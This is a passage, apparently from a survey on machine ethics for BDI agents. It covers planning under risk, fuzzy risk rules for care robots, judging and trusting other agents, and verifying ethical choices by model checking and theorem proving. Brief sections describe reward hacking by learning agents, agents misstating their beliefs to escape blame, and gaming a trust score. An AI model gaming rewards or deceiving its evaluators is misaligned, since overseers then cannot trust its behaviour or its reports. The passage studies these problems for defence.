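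Kolker and colleagues suggest that the regret in the first row comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway. The arithmetic indicates that it comes from Carla's death instead. The second row is consistent with this, since the regret disappears when Hal's welfare takes priority over Carla's.

When Carla's welfare is ranked first, the planner has Hal wait at home, where his chance of surviving all 20 steps is about one in 90 million. Even the smallest risk to Carla would produce the same plan. The designer must therefore still decide how to treat remote risks, now by choosing whether two theories share a rank.

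The program solved each version in under a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. The number of histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend the program for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

### Degrees of risk

The planners above need probabilities, which a care robot may not have. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* instead uses vague descriptions such as "high risk". In its example, a patient refuses medicine. The robot rates the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition from 0 to 10 and converts each rating into degrees of membership in sets such as "medium" and "high". A severity of 6 might belong partly to both. Rules then combine these degrees into a risk level. At low risk the robot accepts the refusal, at medium risk it tries again later,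 and at high risk it tries again at once.

Each rule has a certainty factor. If "severity is high" is true to degree 0.9 and "mental condition is average" to degree 0.8, a rule with certainty factor 0.9 makes "risk is high" true to degree 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The 0.72 measures how well the description "risk is high" fits, not the probability of harm, so it can't show whether a one-in-a-million risk is worth taking.

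The first version of the model left out the long-term effects of missing the medicine. A comparison with a reference model revealed this omission, and in the revised version the robot tries again later if the immediate risk is low but the long-term consequences are medium or high. The revised model still failed one test, where the reference required "try again later" to be true to a degree above 0.7 and the model gave 0.64. Applying the second rule's certainty factor, as the paper's formula requires, would lower the model's result to about 0.51.

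Unlike Ethan, the model does not rank the patient's autonomy against their health. Autonomy affects the outcome only through the rule that the robot should accept a refusal when the risk is low.

### Fitting these methods into a BDI agent

None of these methods runs inside a BDI agent yet. Grandi and colleagues present a formal model and leave its implementation to future work. Kolker and colleagues wrote two programs, both separate from any agent, and the second plans before the agent acts. In the fuzzy system, only the module that calculates risk has been implemented. Kolker and colleagues suggest attaching hypothetical retrospection to a BDI agent as an ethical governor, or using it for all the agent's decisions.

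Other researchers have combined BDI agents with probabilistic planning, though not for ethics. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) proposes replacing the usual plan-selection step with a planner, which generates options, and a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely each option is to succeed. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes LISA, a BDI design that can use such a checker at run time to predict events and choose a strategy. The checker could also calculate the probability of each ethical concern.

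The planner would then have to return probabilities instead of marks, and small errors could matter a lot. With a threshold of 10 in a million, underestimating the risk on the road by a factor of 20 could change where the aircraft lands. The 2023 program also accepts verbal estimates, but its scale has no term for a one-in-a-million risk. The lowest term, "almost certainly not", covers probabilities from 2% to 12%.

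The agent would also need to remember what it has done. If it applied temporal values afresh to each new plan, it would forget the promises it had broken under the last one. It would have to store a policy as an intention, with a test for detecting states the policy doesn't cover.

Computing time is a further obstacle in an emergency. A designer could run the planner before a flight and store the resulting policies as ordinary BDI plans. That would help with foreseeable problems such as low fuel, but not with a brake failure that requires the agent to request new routes on the runway.

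## Judging other agents and deciding whom to trust

An agent that can find a rightful action for itself can use the same procedure to judge another agent's action. It has reason to do so when it depends on others, for instance before it delegates a task or shares a patient's records. The ethical judgement process suits this purpose because it stores beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles separately. A judging agent can replace one of its own stores with what it knows of the other agent's, keep the rest, and see whether the verdict changes.

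### Taking another agent's place

The judging agent computes the set of moral actions and the set of rightful actions, and checks whether the observed action belongs to each. Cointe and colleagues distinguish three kinds of judgement by the information the judge uses. In a blind judgement, the judge knows only what the other agent did, and uses its own beliefs, desires, rules and principles. In a fully informed judgement, it replaces all of these with the other agent's. In a partially informed judgement, it replaces only some of them. This last kind has three forms, depending on whether the judge knows the other agent's situation, its theory of the good or its theory of the right.

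Two of Robin Hood's companions can illustrate the differences. In the 2018 report by Boissier and colleagues, Little John has a moral rule against stealing from the poor, while Friar Tuck has one against all stealing. Suppose that Little John robs the rich Prince John, and that both companions would like the money. Suppose also that Tuck's only principle is to avoid whatever a rule forbids, and that Little John's is to do whatever he desires. Tuck would then judge the robbery as follows:

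| Kind of judgement | What Tuck takes from Little John | Moral verdict | Rightful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | nothing | immoral | no |
| Knowing the situation | beliefs, desires, available actions | immoral | no |
| Knowing the theory of the good | value supports, moral rules, available actions | not immoral | yes |
| Knowing the theory of the right | principles and their order | immoral | yes |
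| Fully informed | all of these | not immoral | yes |

Little John's moral rules make a difference here, but his beliefs don't, because Tuck's rule protects rich and poor alike. A judge that borrows another agent's moral rules also needs that agent's list of actions, since moral rules can refer to specific actions. This form of judgement lets an agent hold a physician to a medical code that doesn't bind the agent itself. An agent can also borrow principles to estimate how somebody else would judge it.

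A fully informed judge tests whether an agent followed its own ethics. Little John passes this test, although his only principle is to do what he wants. Learning more about a thief can make a judge more lenient simply because the judge then applies more of the thief's standards.

### Little John's gift to Peter

Cointe and colleagues test the method in their Robin Hood program. Robin believes that Paul is poor and Peter is rich, while Little John believes the reverse. Little John gives money to Peter, and Robin judges him twice, first on his own beliefs and then on Little John's:

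| | Robin's beliefs | Little John's beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Who is poor | Paul | Peter |
| Highest principle that the gift to Peter passes | nR, fifth in Robin's order | dutNR, second in Robin's order |
| Rightful action | give to Paul | give to Peter |
| Verdict on Little John | unethical | ethical |

Robin uses the same moral rules and the same ranking in both judgements. He can conclude from the result that he and Little John disagree about the facts and not about ethics, so he has reason to correct his friend instead of shunning him. But the model does not test whether Little John had good grounds for his belief. An agent that never looked into who was poor gets the same verdict as one that looked carefully and got it wrong.

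The printed code for blind judgement is cruder than the description. It amounts to this:

```
B is ethical in A's view if B has done at least one action that is rightful for A.
B is unethical in A's view if B has acted, but has done no such action.
```

Robin's only rightful action is to give to Paul. Paul can't do this himself, because he is too poor to give anything and would be both giver and recipient, so Robin must consider him unethical whatever he does, even if he only waits. But somebody who gave money to Paul and then stole it back would count as ethical, because one rightful action is enough. Judging each action separately would solve the problem of the thief. Paul's case is harder, because a blind judge doesn't know what else the other agent could have done.

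The faulty selection rule in the group's 2017 article allows every action open to Robin, so he would approve of the gift to Peter whatever Little John believed.

### From single verdicts to trust

One verdict is a poor basis for choosing a partner. In the 2018 report, the judge collects its verdicts on another agent over a period and combines them into an image, which is its stored assessment of that agent. The image starts as a weighted share:

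```
share = total weight of the compliant actions / total weight of all the judged actions
```

An action is compliant if it was rightful by the judge's standards at the time. The judge converts the weighted share of compliant actions into a grade, and the weights can reflect how recent each action was or how serious its consequences were. In the group's market program, a share below 0.4 is "improper", a share from 0.4 up to 0.6 is "neutral", and anything higher is "congruent".

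Suppose Robin has watched Little John do eight things. By Robin's standards, the first four were wrong and the last four were rightful.

| Weighting | Calculation | Share | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions count equally | 4 / 8 | 0.50 | neutral |
| The last four count double | 8 / 12 | 0.67 | congruent |
| One early robbery counts ten times | 4 / 17 | 0.24 | improper |

The same record can earn any of the three grades depending on the weights, so whoever sets them strongly influences whom the agent trusts. The boundaries between grades matter too. Elsewhere in the report, Boissier and colleagues give an example in which "congruent" starts at 0.75, a score Little John would not reach under any of these weightings.

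When the grade reaches a threshold, the judge adds a belief that it trusts the other agent. It can use this belief like any other, for example as a condition in a plan for delegating a task. It can also use the belief in its ethical reasoning if a designer writes a value support saying that delegating promotes responsibility only if the judge trusts the agent that receives the task, or a moral rule that it is immoral to be dishonest with an agent one trusts to be honest.

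Rules like these can spread a mistake. Suppose Robin distrusts Little John because of the gift to Peter, and Marian asks Little John to carry some money for her. By Robin's standards, Marian has acted irresponsibly, so his image of her also gets worse.

An agent keeps one ethical image of each acquaintance, but it can keep several moral images, each based on a different set of moral rules. Friar Tuck could trust Little John to be generous without trusting him around other people's property. Trust based on a moral image seems more useful, since most cooperation depends on only some of a partner's morals.

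Because the image is a proportion, it doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A stranger who has done one rightful thing has an image of 1. If all actions have equal weight, an agent could exploit the measure by making a hundred small gifts and then committing one large robbery, which would leave its image at 0.99. Weighting actions by their consequences would help, provided the judge can estimate those consequences.

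The printed definition has another loophole because it treats behaviour as a set of actions, in which a repeated action appears only once. If an agent makes the same trade rightly once and wrongly 99 times, that trade is in both the compliant and the non-compliant set, and the formula gives a share of 1. The market program avoids this by keeping running counts.

Judging others is an action, so an agent can have moral rules about it. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Éthique collective dans les systèmes multi-agents*, suggest that an agent might consider it immoral to judge others when its own perception is unreliable or it has seen too little of their behaviour. The 2018 report adds tolerance, which means applying a low moral threshold until the judge has observed enough, and forgiveness, which means giving more weight to recent actions. Following a 1960 paper by the philosopher H.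 J. N. Horsburgh, Boissier and colleagues formulate the rule that building trust without tolerance and forgiveness is immoral. In the example above, forgiveness raises Little John from neutral to congruent.

### Traders that judge one another

*Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2020) demonstrates the model with share-trading agents. According to the group's talk slides, the market had six assets and all the agents could see every order. Whenever a purchase matched a sale, the agents updated their images of the traders involved.

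As described in the 2018 report, the ethical agents formed three groups, each with a different theory of the good. There were random traders too, some of which traded only one asset. One ethical agent's images of the others developed like this:

- Agents with the judge's own ethics stayed close to one another.
- Random traders confined to one asset stayed at exactly 0 or 1, because every trade open to them was wrong, or acceptable, in the judge's view.
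- The remaining agents slowly settled at values that reflected how they traded.

The images therefore track behaviour as the designers intended. But a trader that places random orders for an asset the judge approves of gets a perfect score, although it has no ethics. Boissier and colleagues acknowledge that the model assesses only whether behaviour conforms to an ethics, not the intentions behind it. The score may be good enough for predicting what the random trader will do in the same market, but it would be a bad reason to give that trader a different job.

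The demonstration also doesn't extend to cooperation. The agents form beliefs about whom to trust, but the published results don't measure whether they choose better partners or whether the market works better as a result. Testing this would require a task that agents can delegate and a comparison with agents that choose partners at random or by past profits.

### Judges that train other agents

A judgement can also change the behaviour of the agent that receives it. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Combine Reasoning and Learning for an Ethical Behavior*, Chaput, Duval and colleagues (2021) use symbolic judges to train agents that learn by trial and error. The agents act in the simulated electricity grid that Chaput later used to study users' preferences.

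Each learning agent represents a household, an office or a school. At every step it chooses six amounts: how much energy to consume from the local grid, consume from its own battery, store, give away, buy and sell. Four judging agents then assess the choice, each by the moral rules for one value:

| Value | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Security of supply | the agent improves its occupants' comfort |
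| Affordability | the agent doesn't pay too much |
| Inclusiveness | comfort is similar across the grid |
| Environmental sustainability | the agent avoids exchanges with the national grid |

Each of the four judges gives verdicts of "moral", "immoral" or "neutral". The system converts each judge's verdicts into a number and merges the four numbers into one reward, which the learning agent tries to increase.

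The judges borrow value supports and moral rules from the ethical judgement process, but not its ranked principles. This is probably because the principles compare an action with its alternatives, and here there are far too many alternatives to list. Robin Hood's program works through eleven options. *Apprentissage de comportements éthiques multi-valeurs par combinaison d'agents juges symboliques* (Chaput, Duval and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that can consume any whole number of watts from 0 to 1,000, and so has 1,001 options. If the agent also chooses how much to buy on the same scale, it has just over a million, and with six such amounts it would have about a billion billion.

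Chaput and colleagues ran the simulation with small and medium-sized grids, and with daily or yearly patterns of energy need. In some runs all the judges were active from the start, while in others the researchers added or removed moral rules partway through. The conference poster reports that the method worked at both sizes and that the learning agents adapted to the rule changes. This is an advantage over a fixed ranking, because a designer can add a value without rewriting the agents that have to respect it. However, the comparison uses the rewards the agents received, so it measures how well they satisfied the judges. Whether the resulting distribution of energy was fair depends on the judges' rules.

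Merging the rewards also hides conflicts between judges. Suppose a household buys power from the national grid on a freezing night, which the comfort judge rates highly and the environmental judge rates poorly. If the rewards are averaged, the result could equal the reward for an action that both judges rate as middling. The learning agent can't tell these cases apart, so it can't learn that it faced a dilemma. The talk slides propose letting the judges argue or negotiate instead, and Chaput's later work keeps their rewards separate so that the agent can recognise a dilemma.

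Any learner that pursues a reward may find ways to earn it that the designer didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. Chaput built a second type of judge, which weighs arguments for and against an action, and considers it very effective at preventing reward hacking. One argument can defeat another, so a designer who notices a loophole can add an argument that closes it. For example, the argument "this household gave energy away" could lose to "it took the same amount back an hour later".

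Chaput and colleagues contrast their approach with ethical layers like the one Bremner and colleagues built, which constrain an agent without teaching it anything. A trained agent may generalise to situations that no rule covers. But an ethical layer can stop a bad action, whereas a low reward only makes the agent less likely to repeat it, and Chaput and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee the agents' moral compliance. They also recognise a privacy problem, because the judges may need extensive data about each household. They suggest anonymising the data or letting the judges see less of it, which would make the judgements less informed.

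### Motives that the judge cannot see

An agent can learn about another's beliefs and ethics by being told or by inferring them from behaviour, but neither method is reliable. If Robin asks Little John why he robbed Paul, Little John can answer that he thought Paul was rich. Given that belief, the robbery breaks none of Robin's rules, so Robin clears him in a partially informed judgement. Agents therefore gain more from misstating their beliefs when a judge gives stated beliefs more weight.

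Robin could check the excuse against Little John's other actions. For example, someone who thought Paul was rich would not have given him money the day before. The published model doesn't include this consistency check, and a careful liar could prepare for it.

Inference from behaviour has a different weakness because different rules can produce the same conduct. If Friar Tuck never steals, Little John can establish that Tuck obeys the rule against robbing the poor. As Boissier and colleagues point out, he can't establish that Tuck follows a more general rule against robbing anyone. He would have to see Tuck pass up a good opportunity to rob a rich man, and even then Tuck might only have been afraid of getting caught.

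An unfavourable image also doesn't identify the cause of the disagreement. The other agent may have different beliefs, different moral rules or a different ranking of principles, and each calls for a different response. The judge could try the substitutions one at a time to see which removes the disagreement, as Robin does with the gift to Peter, but it would need information that the other agent may be hiding.

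### Tolerating a different ethics

An image measures how far another agent's conduct agrees with the judge's ethics. Cointe and colleagues say that such an evaluation compares two ethics without declaring either absolutely good or bad. In their example, a non-violent agent that watches another use force in self-defence could understand the other's rules and principle without sharing them.

This tolerance is hard to keep up once agents use image to decide whom to trust. An agent that trusts only those with a "congruent" image will end up working with agents like itself, and will treat a conscientious agent from another moral tradition much as it treats a careless one. This might be acceptable if a hospital's software refuses to share records with agents that ignore medical confidentiality, but it is harder to defend if two charities' agents can't cooperate because one accepts donations from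 breweries.

Trust can also be one-sided. Tuck's ban on all stealing includes Little John's ban on stealing from the poor, so Tuck never breaks Little John's rule, but Little John regularly breaks Tuck's. Little John will therefore trust Tuck about theft, while Tuck will distrust him. In general, agents with fewer prohibitions will accept more partners than will accept them.

All these comparisons depend on the shared ontology of values and valuations, and Cointe and colleagues leave agents with different vocabularies to future work. Two companies that built their agents independently would probably not share an ontology. One agent might have a value called "loyalty" that the other lacks, or rate actions from 0 to 10 where the other has only "moral" and "immoral". Somebody would then have to decide whether a 6 meets a threshold of "at least moral".

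If two agents both have a value called "fairness", but one designer meant equal shares and the other meant shares in proportion to need, the agents will exchange moral rules without any error message and misjudge each other. This can be worse than if one agent had no value called "fairness" at all.

### From individual verdicts to a collective ethics

Agents that work together may need a collective ethics as well as their own. Cointe and colleagues define this as a set of moral rules and ethical principles that guides agents' joint actions in a temporary coalition or a lasting organisation. It can be explicit, like a medical code that agents must accept before they can access patients' data, or implicit, existing only because agents with similar ethics have chosen to work with one another.

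Suppose Friar Tuck joins Robin's Merry Men, who rob the rich. The group could treat his rule against stealing as a personal exception, or change its own ethics to suit him. Tuck could set his rule aside while he acts for the group. If neither side gives way, he could limit himself to actions that both his ethics and the group's allow, such as giving to the poor. The Sheriff of Nottingham, who opposes all theft, might think worse of Tuck for joining, although he has never seen Tuck steal.

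Even if every member of the band held an accurate image of every other member, the group would still have no rule for dividing the proceeds of a robbery. The members could try to merge their rankings, but they would face the same difficulties as any method of combining people's preferences. Cointe and colleagues suggest that agents could instead reach a coherent set of rules through argument, each using its own ethics as a source of proposals. They also draw on research about human organisations, in which people behave ethically partly to avoid guilt at breaking their own rules and shame at breaking the group's. The research group's later slides list a model of shame as future work.

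Boissier and colleagues approach the subject from another direction, with mathematical games about how groups form. Each agent ranks the groups it could belong to, and a solution divides all the agents into groups in such a way that nobody will move. Economists call these hedonic games, though they have no connection with the hedonic agents that only follow their desires. What counts as a reason to move is normally the same for everyone. Boissier and colleagues let it vary, and use it to represent a value:

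- Under liberty, an agent may move if this makes nobody worse off in the group it leaves or the group it joins, even if the agent itself loses by it.
- Under altruism, an agent moves by itself when this makes at least one other agent better off and no other agent worse off.
- Under hedonism, an agent moves only if it gains and so does everyone in both groups. The model is a maxim of the French writer Nicolas de Chamfort about enjoying life and helping others to enjoy it without harming anyone.

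The report uses an example with two agents to prove that some games have no stable solution under liberty or altruism. In the example, Little John would like to work with Tuck, but Tuck would rather work alone.

| Both agents follow | If they are apart | If they are together |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Little John joins Tuck | Tuck leaves |
| Altruism | Tuck joins Little John | Little John leaves |
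| Liberty | Tuck joins Little John | Little John leaves |
| Hedonism | nobody moves | nobody moves |

Little John wants to partner with Tuck, but Tuck dislikes the partnership. If both are selfish, they never settle, because Little John pursues Tuck and Tuck escapes. If both are altruists, they don't settle either, because each keeps giving up his own preference for the other's. Under hedonism, they can settle either together or apart, so if they start out together, Tuck has to stay because leaving would disappoint Little John.

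The liberty row shows a problem with the definition. The model treats every move that liberty permits as one the agent wants to make, so Tuck joins Little John merely because he is free to. Most people would say that a free agent may stay where it is. Requiring the agent to prefer the new group would fix this. Neither agent would then move in this example, as under hedonism.

Agents in one game can also follow different criteria. In 1,000 random games of each size, Boissier and colleagues found a division that satisfied every agent's criterion in about 80% of games with three agents, but only about 40% with seven. They then let each agent rank several criteria and fall back on a lower one if necessary. They compare divisions lexicographically, much as Ethan compares plans, first minimizing the largest concession any agent makes, then the second largest, and so on. Of 10,000 random games with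 five agents, about 60% needed no concession, and in another 31% a single agent had to move one place down its list.

These figures come from random preferences, and real agents' preferences would have patterns. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of agents, because seven agents can form groups in 877 ways and ten in 115,975.

The two halves of the project are still separate. The games take each agent's ranking of groups as given, while the trust model produces opinions about individuals but does not form groups. Boissier and colleagues name combining the two as the main task ahead. The obvious way to combine them is to have each agent rank groups by its images of their members. But Little John trusts Tuck more than Tuck trusts him, so the combined model could easily produce the game in which two self-interested agents never settle.

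## Proving that the agent follows its ranking

An agent that judges others by their behaviour learns only from the situations it has seen. A designer who has an agent's code can check what the program would choose in every situation it could meet. A model checker does this automatically by exploring every state the program can reach and reporting whether a stated property holds in all of them. If the property fails, the tool supplies a counterexample, a sequence of events that leads to the failure. Dennis and colleagues designed Ethan with this kind of check in mind.

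### Exploring every run of a program

The tool used for the proof is Agent Java Pathfinder (AJPF), an extension of Java Pathfinder, which runs Java programs and can save a program's state, return to it later and continue differently. Many model checkers work on a simplified model of a program, which somebody has to write and may get wrong. AJPF checks the agent's own code, which is much slower but avoids errors from writing a separate model.

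Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2014), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, explain the method. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The verifier works out from the code what the agent could perceive, such as an intruder ahead.
2. AJPF runs the agent until it next looks at the world, then saves the state.
3. It supplies one combination of perceptions and lets the agent continue.
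4. When the run ends or reaches a state AJPF has already examined, AJPF returns to a saved state and supplies a different combination.
5. It stops when it has tried every combination or found a run that breaks the property.

An intruder in such a check can disappear and reappear from one moment to the next. The result therefore doesn't depend on any forecast of how intruders behave, but AJPF spends time checking runs that could never happen.

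The verifier writes properties in a temporal logic with extra operators for the agent's mental states:

```
B f    the agent believes f
G f    the agent has f as a goal
I f    the agent has f as a goal and has selected a plan for it
A f    the last action to change the environment was the agent's action f
P f    f is true in the environment, whether or not the agent believes it
□ p    p is true at every moment from now on
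◇ p    p is true at some moment
```

(Grandi and colleagues write "always" as G, but here G stands for a goal.) For a robot that searches collapsed buildings, one property is:

```
B found_human → ◇( B is_free ∨ I make_free )
```

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then at some point it either believes the person is free or intends to free them. This property doesn't require the person to get out.

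Dennis and colleagues aim to prove that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They chose this goal over that of a conventional safety proof, which tries to establish that nothing bad ever happens. Nobody can model the physical world completely, so a conventional proof would depend on assumptions that its users might never notice.

Their formula for this, □B¬bad, doesn't quite match their explanation of it. The formula requires the agent to believe at every moment that nothing bad is happening. They explain it as the agent never believing that something bad is happening, which would be □¬B bad. An agent with no information satisfies only the second formula. AJPF's belief operator applies to simple statements without a "not", so a verifier would most naturally check the second formula, and an aircraft with no working sensors would pass that check.

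### Ethan's four properties

Dennis and colleagues checked Ethan on the encounter with the erratic intruder. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that the planner's three options could succeed or fail in every possible order. They also made the agent record, as extra beliefs, which plans applied, which it had tried, and which concerns each one violated. Then they proved four properties:

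```
□( B concern(φ1) → B others_violate([φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4]) )
□( B concern(φ2) → B others_violate([φ2, φ3, φ4]) )
□( B concern(φ3) → B others_violate([φ3, φ4]) )
□( B concern(φ4) → B others_violate([φ4]) )
```

Here φ1 is breaking the right-turn rule, φ2 is breaking the 500-foot rule, φ3 is hitting an object on the ground and φ4 is hitting an aircraft. The belief concern(φ) means that the selected plan violates φ, and others_violate(L) means that every untried plan violates at least one concern in the list L. The last line means that the agent risks hitting an aircraft only if every plan it hasn't tried carries the same risk. Together, the lines mean that whenever the selected plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious.

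Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer and covered 54 states.

The properties don't match the ranking exactly. Ethan ranks the two Rules of the Air equally, but the second line leaves φ1 out of its list, so an agent that broke the 500-foot rule when it could have broken the right-turn rule instead would fail the check. This caused no trouble because no plan in the scenario breaks the 500-foot rule alone.

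The properties are also too weak to rule out some violations of the ranking. Suppose the left turn has failed and a faulty agent makes an emergency landing when it could return to base. Both plans risk hitting an aircraft, but the landing also violates two lesser concerns. All four properties still hold, because the untried return to base violates φ4, which is in every list. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, but they don't print them.

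They call the work preliminary and leave open how it scales. They also worry that adding beliefs to a program just to verify it could change what the program does.

### What the proof covers

The four properties concern only whether the program follows its policy, not whether the policy is right or whether the agent's beliefs match the world. The table shows which faults they would detect in the intruder scenario.

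| Fault | Detected? |
|---|---|
| The agent returns to base before trying the left turn | yes |
| The agent makes an emergency landing when it could return to base | no |
| Someone reverses the ranks in the program only | yes |
| Someone reverses the ranks in the program and the properties | no |
| The planner forgets to mark a plan as risking a collision | no |
| The sensors miss the intruder | no |

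A reversed ranking can pass verification because the lists in the properties also express an order of severity. If a verifier generated these lists automatically from the reversed brake-failure listing, AJPF would confirm that the agent follows its policy as it heads for the manned aircraft. Someone who wrote the lists from the intended order, without looking at the program, would find the error immediately.

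The 2016 journal version by Dennis and colleagues, which sets out a more general theory of ethical plan selection, also includes a check relevant to the policy. According to Dennis and Fisher, the researchers used the low-fuel emergency landing, with an empty field as a fourth site, and checked the aircraft's choice for every combination of available sites. One property they checked was that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

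This property is written in terms of landing sites instead of ranks, so a verifier can't copy a mistake into it from the policy. It still wouldn't detect reversed ranks, because landing in the empty field violates no principle and the agent would choose it under any ranking. A property stating that the aircraft lands among people only as a last resort would detect the reversal.

### Checking the governors

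The consequence engine chooses among a robot's actions by simulating their outcomes. Dennis and colleagues first checked the engine and the robot together, on the grid with the hole. They proved that the robot always reached its goal, but they couldn't prove that nobody fell in, because one of the two people sometimes did. They did prove, for each person, the narrower result that if the robot believes the person is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the person has fallen in.

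This property held because, whenever both people needed help at the same time, the hole happened to lie between the robot and the second person. Otherwise it should have failed in those cases, since the robot can only go to one of them. If the robot had started with a different move, the property could have failed without any change in the robot's ethics.

The researchers also checked the engine without a grid. A test environment offered it four unnamed actions, each with any mixture of four outcomes: a person falls, the robot falls, a person has a collision, or the robot has a collision. That gives 16 mixtures per action and 65,536 combinations for the four actions. In all of them, the engine selected an action that made a person fall only if every other action did too.

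The proof is correct for the cases it covers, but an action in this test could have each outcome only once, so the test never included several people suffering the same harm. In such cases the proved property is false, because the engine adds up harms and would let one person fall to avoid bumping three.

Bremner and colleagues checked the BDI agent in their robot's ethical layer, which compares tasks under Asimov's laws. They wrote it in Python, which AJPF can't run, so they built a translator that turns the agent's rules into a Java model. For full assurance, they recommend a model checker that works on Python directly. They proved one property for each law:

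- The robot selects a task that puts the person in significant danger only if the alternative is more dangerous for the person.
- It selects a task that obeys its orders less well only if the task is safer for the person.
- It selects a task that is more dangerous for itself only if the task is safer for the person or obeys its orders better.

The difficulty grew steeply with the number of tasks:

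| Tasks compared | States | Time per property |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three, with no assumptions | unknown | stopped after a week |
| Three, with consistent comparisons | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

With no assumptions, AJPF tries impossible results as well as possible ones. It might give the agent results in which task 1 is safer than task 2, task 2 is safer than task 3, and task 3 is safer than task 1. No task then beats all the others, so the robot selects none. AJPF quickly found such a case when Bremner and colleagues tried to prove that the robot always selects a task. Real distances can't produce such a cycle, so the researchers ruled cycles out, and the proof then succeeded in about three days. They suggest turning such assumptions into a monitor that runs on the robot and reacts if one is violated, because the proof doesn't cover that situation.

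The proofs cover how the agent uses the comparisons, but not how the Python code calculates them. AJPF supplied every possible result without running that code. If the code rated tasks as better when they left the person closer to danger, as the paper's printed formula does, all three proofs would still succeed.

The printed properties also test a belief called "current_plan", but the agent records its choice as "current_task". A statement like "if the agent believes X, then Y" can't fail if the agent never believes X, so with the printed name the properties would hold for any robot. This is probably a misprint, but a verifier can catch such errors by checking that the "if" part of each property is sometimes true.

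### Proof without listing the cases

Bremner and colleagues consider three tasks enough for the proof because their planner adds three to those the controller proposes. But in their rescue experiments the robot compared five. For each pair of tasks, three comparisons have three possible results each and a tie-break has two, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations. This gives up to 157,464 combinations for the three pairs that three tasks form, and about 200 quadrillion for the ten pairs that five tasks form. Excluding circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, reduces these numbers, but they still grow very fast as tasks are added.

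Theorem proving derives a property from the rules by logic instead of trying each case, so a short argument can cover any number of tasks. The robot selects a task only if it ranks above every other task. If another task would follow the robot's orders better, the selected task must be safer for the person, because the person's safety is the only principle ranked above obedience.

Boissier and colleagues propose to automate such proofs with GDT4MAS, a framework by Bruno Mermet and Gaële Simon. The designer describes the agent as a tree, with its main goal at the top and subgoals below. Each goal has a condition that holds after it succeeds and, if the goal can fail, another that holds after it fails. Software turns the tree into many small logical statements, called proof obligations, and an automatic theorem prover tries to prove each one. If it proves them all, the agent is correct, however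 many states the agent can reach.

GDT4MAS proves invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, so a ranking of moral rules has to become an invariant. A moral rule in this framework states which choices are allowed in which circumstances. If rule R1 ranks above rule R2, the invariant is roughly this:

```
if R1 applies, the choice is one that R1 allows
if only R2 applies, the choice is one that R2 allows
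if both apply and some choice satisfies both, the choice satisfies both
```

In one example, agent C has to tell agents A and B why a proposed meeting date doesn't suit it. One rule requires C to give the true reason, and a higher-ranked rule forbids hurting anybody. Of the four possible answers, a1 and a3 would hurt A, and a4 would hurt B. If the true reason is a2, C must tell both agents a2. If it is a1, C must tell B the truth and give A either a2 or a4, which are both false. An agent proven to follow this ranking would therefore lie to A, who could find out by asking B.

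The full formula has a flaw when a rule has several clauses, because it compares the clauses of the two rules one pair at a time. Suppose R1 allows a or b, while one clause of R2 allows a or c and another allows b or c. Comparing R1 with the first clause leaves only a, and comparing it with the second leaves only b. No choice satisfies the invariant, so the theorem prover would have to reject every agent, even though R1 allows either a or b.

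The method so far handles two moral rules, and the example gives the formulas an agent must satisfy but doesn't show that any agent satisfies them. The formulas are in first-order logic, and no theorem prover can settle every statement in that logic, so some true ones may need human help to prove. Boissier and colleagues consider it an advantage that a designer can prove a specification before anyone has written the program. But the programmer can still make mistakes when implementing it, and AJPF is better suited to detecting those because it works on the code.

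### Which properties to prove

Verification checks a system against a specification, but Dennis and Fisher point out that nobody can write down in full what it means for an ethical agent to always do the right thing. People disagree about trolley problems, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing one, and small changes in the story change their answers.

Dennis and Fisher want an agent's explicitly encoded values and priorities checked even when the people affected have supplied them and approved the encoding. They use the smart home that left people in a fire as a counterexample to the argument that such an agent would be correct by construction and need no further verification. They sort the properties they have proved into two kinds.

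Implementation properties establish that the agent applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always takes the least unethical option. Ethan's four properties and those based on Asimov's laws are of this kind. Scenario properties establish that the designer chose the right rules, by testing cases in which people know what should happen. Examples are the emergency landing and the requirement that the smart home always evacuate people in a fire, day or night. The home fails this scenario property, although it would pass an implementation check because it applied the doctrine of double effect as written.

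Scenario properties are useful because people who disagree about moral theories often agree about particular cases. But somebody has to think of each case. A designer can also adjust an encoding until it passes every scenario without knowing what else has changed. The repair that Dennis and Fisher favour for the smart home lets it evacuate people, but the same change could permit something they would want to forbid.

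Some useful properties don't depend on agreement about cases or theories. For example, no two plans should each be more ethical than the other. The printed definition of Ethan's order allows this when concerns share a high rank. The problem can't appear in the intruder scenario because concerns there share only the lowest rank. Dennis and Fisher present their two kinds of property as a first step and ask other researchers for a more systematic list.

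Other researchers have begun to check the rules before an agent uses them. Scandurra, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Specification and Analysis of Ethical Requirements in Autonomous Systems*, use formal methods to test whether social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules are correct and well formed. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, automatically build a model of a system's obligatory, permissible and forbidden actions, which a model checker can query. They have a prototype and have tested how much computation it needs.

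### Explanations for people who can't read the proof

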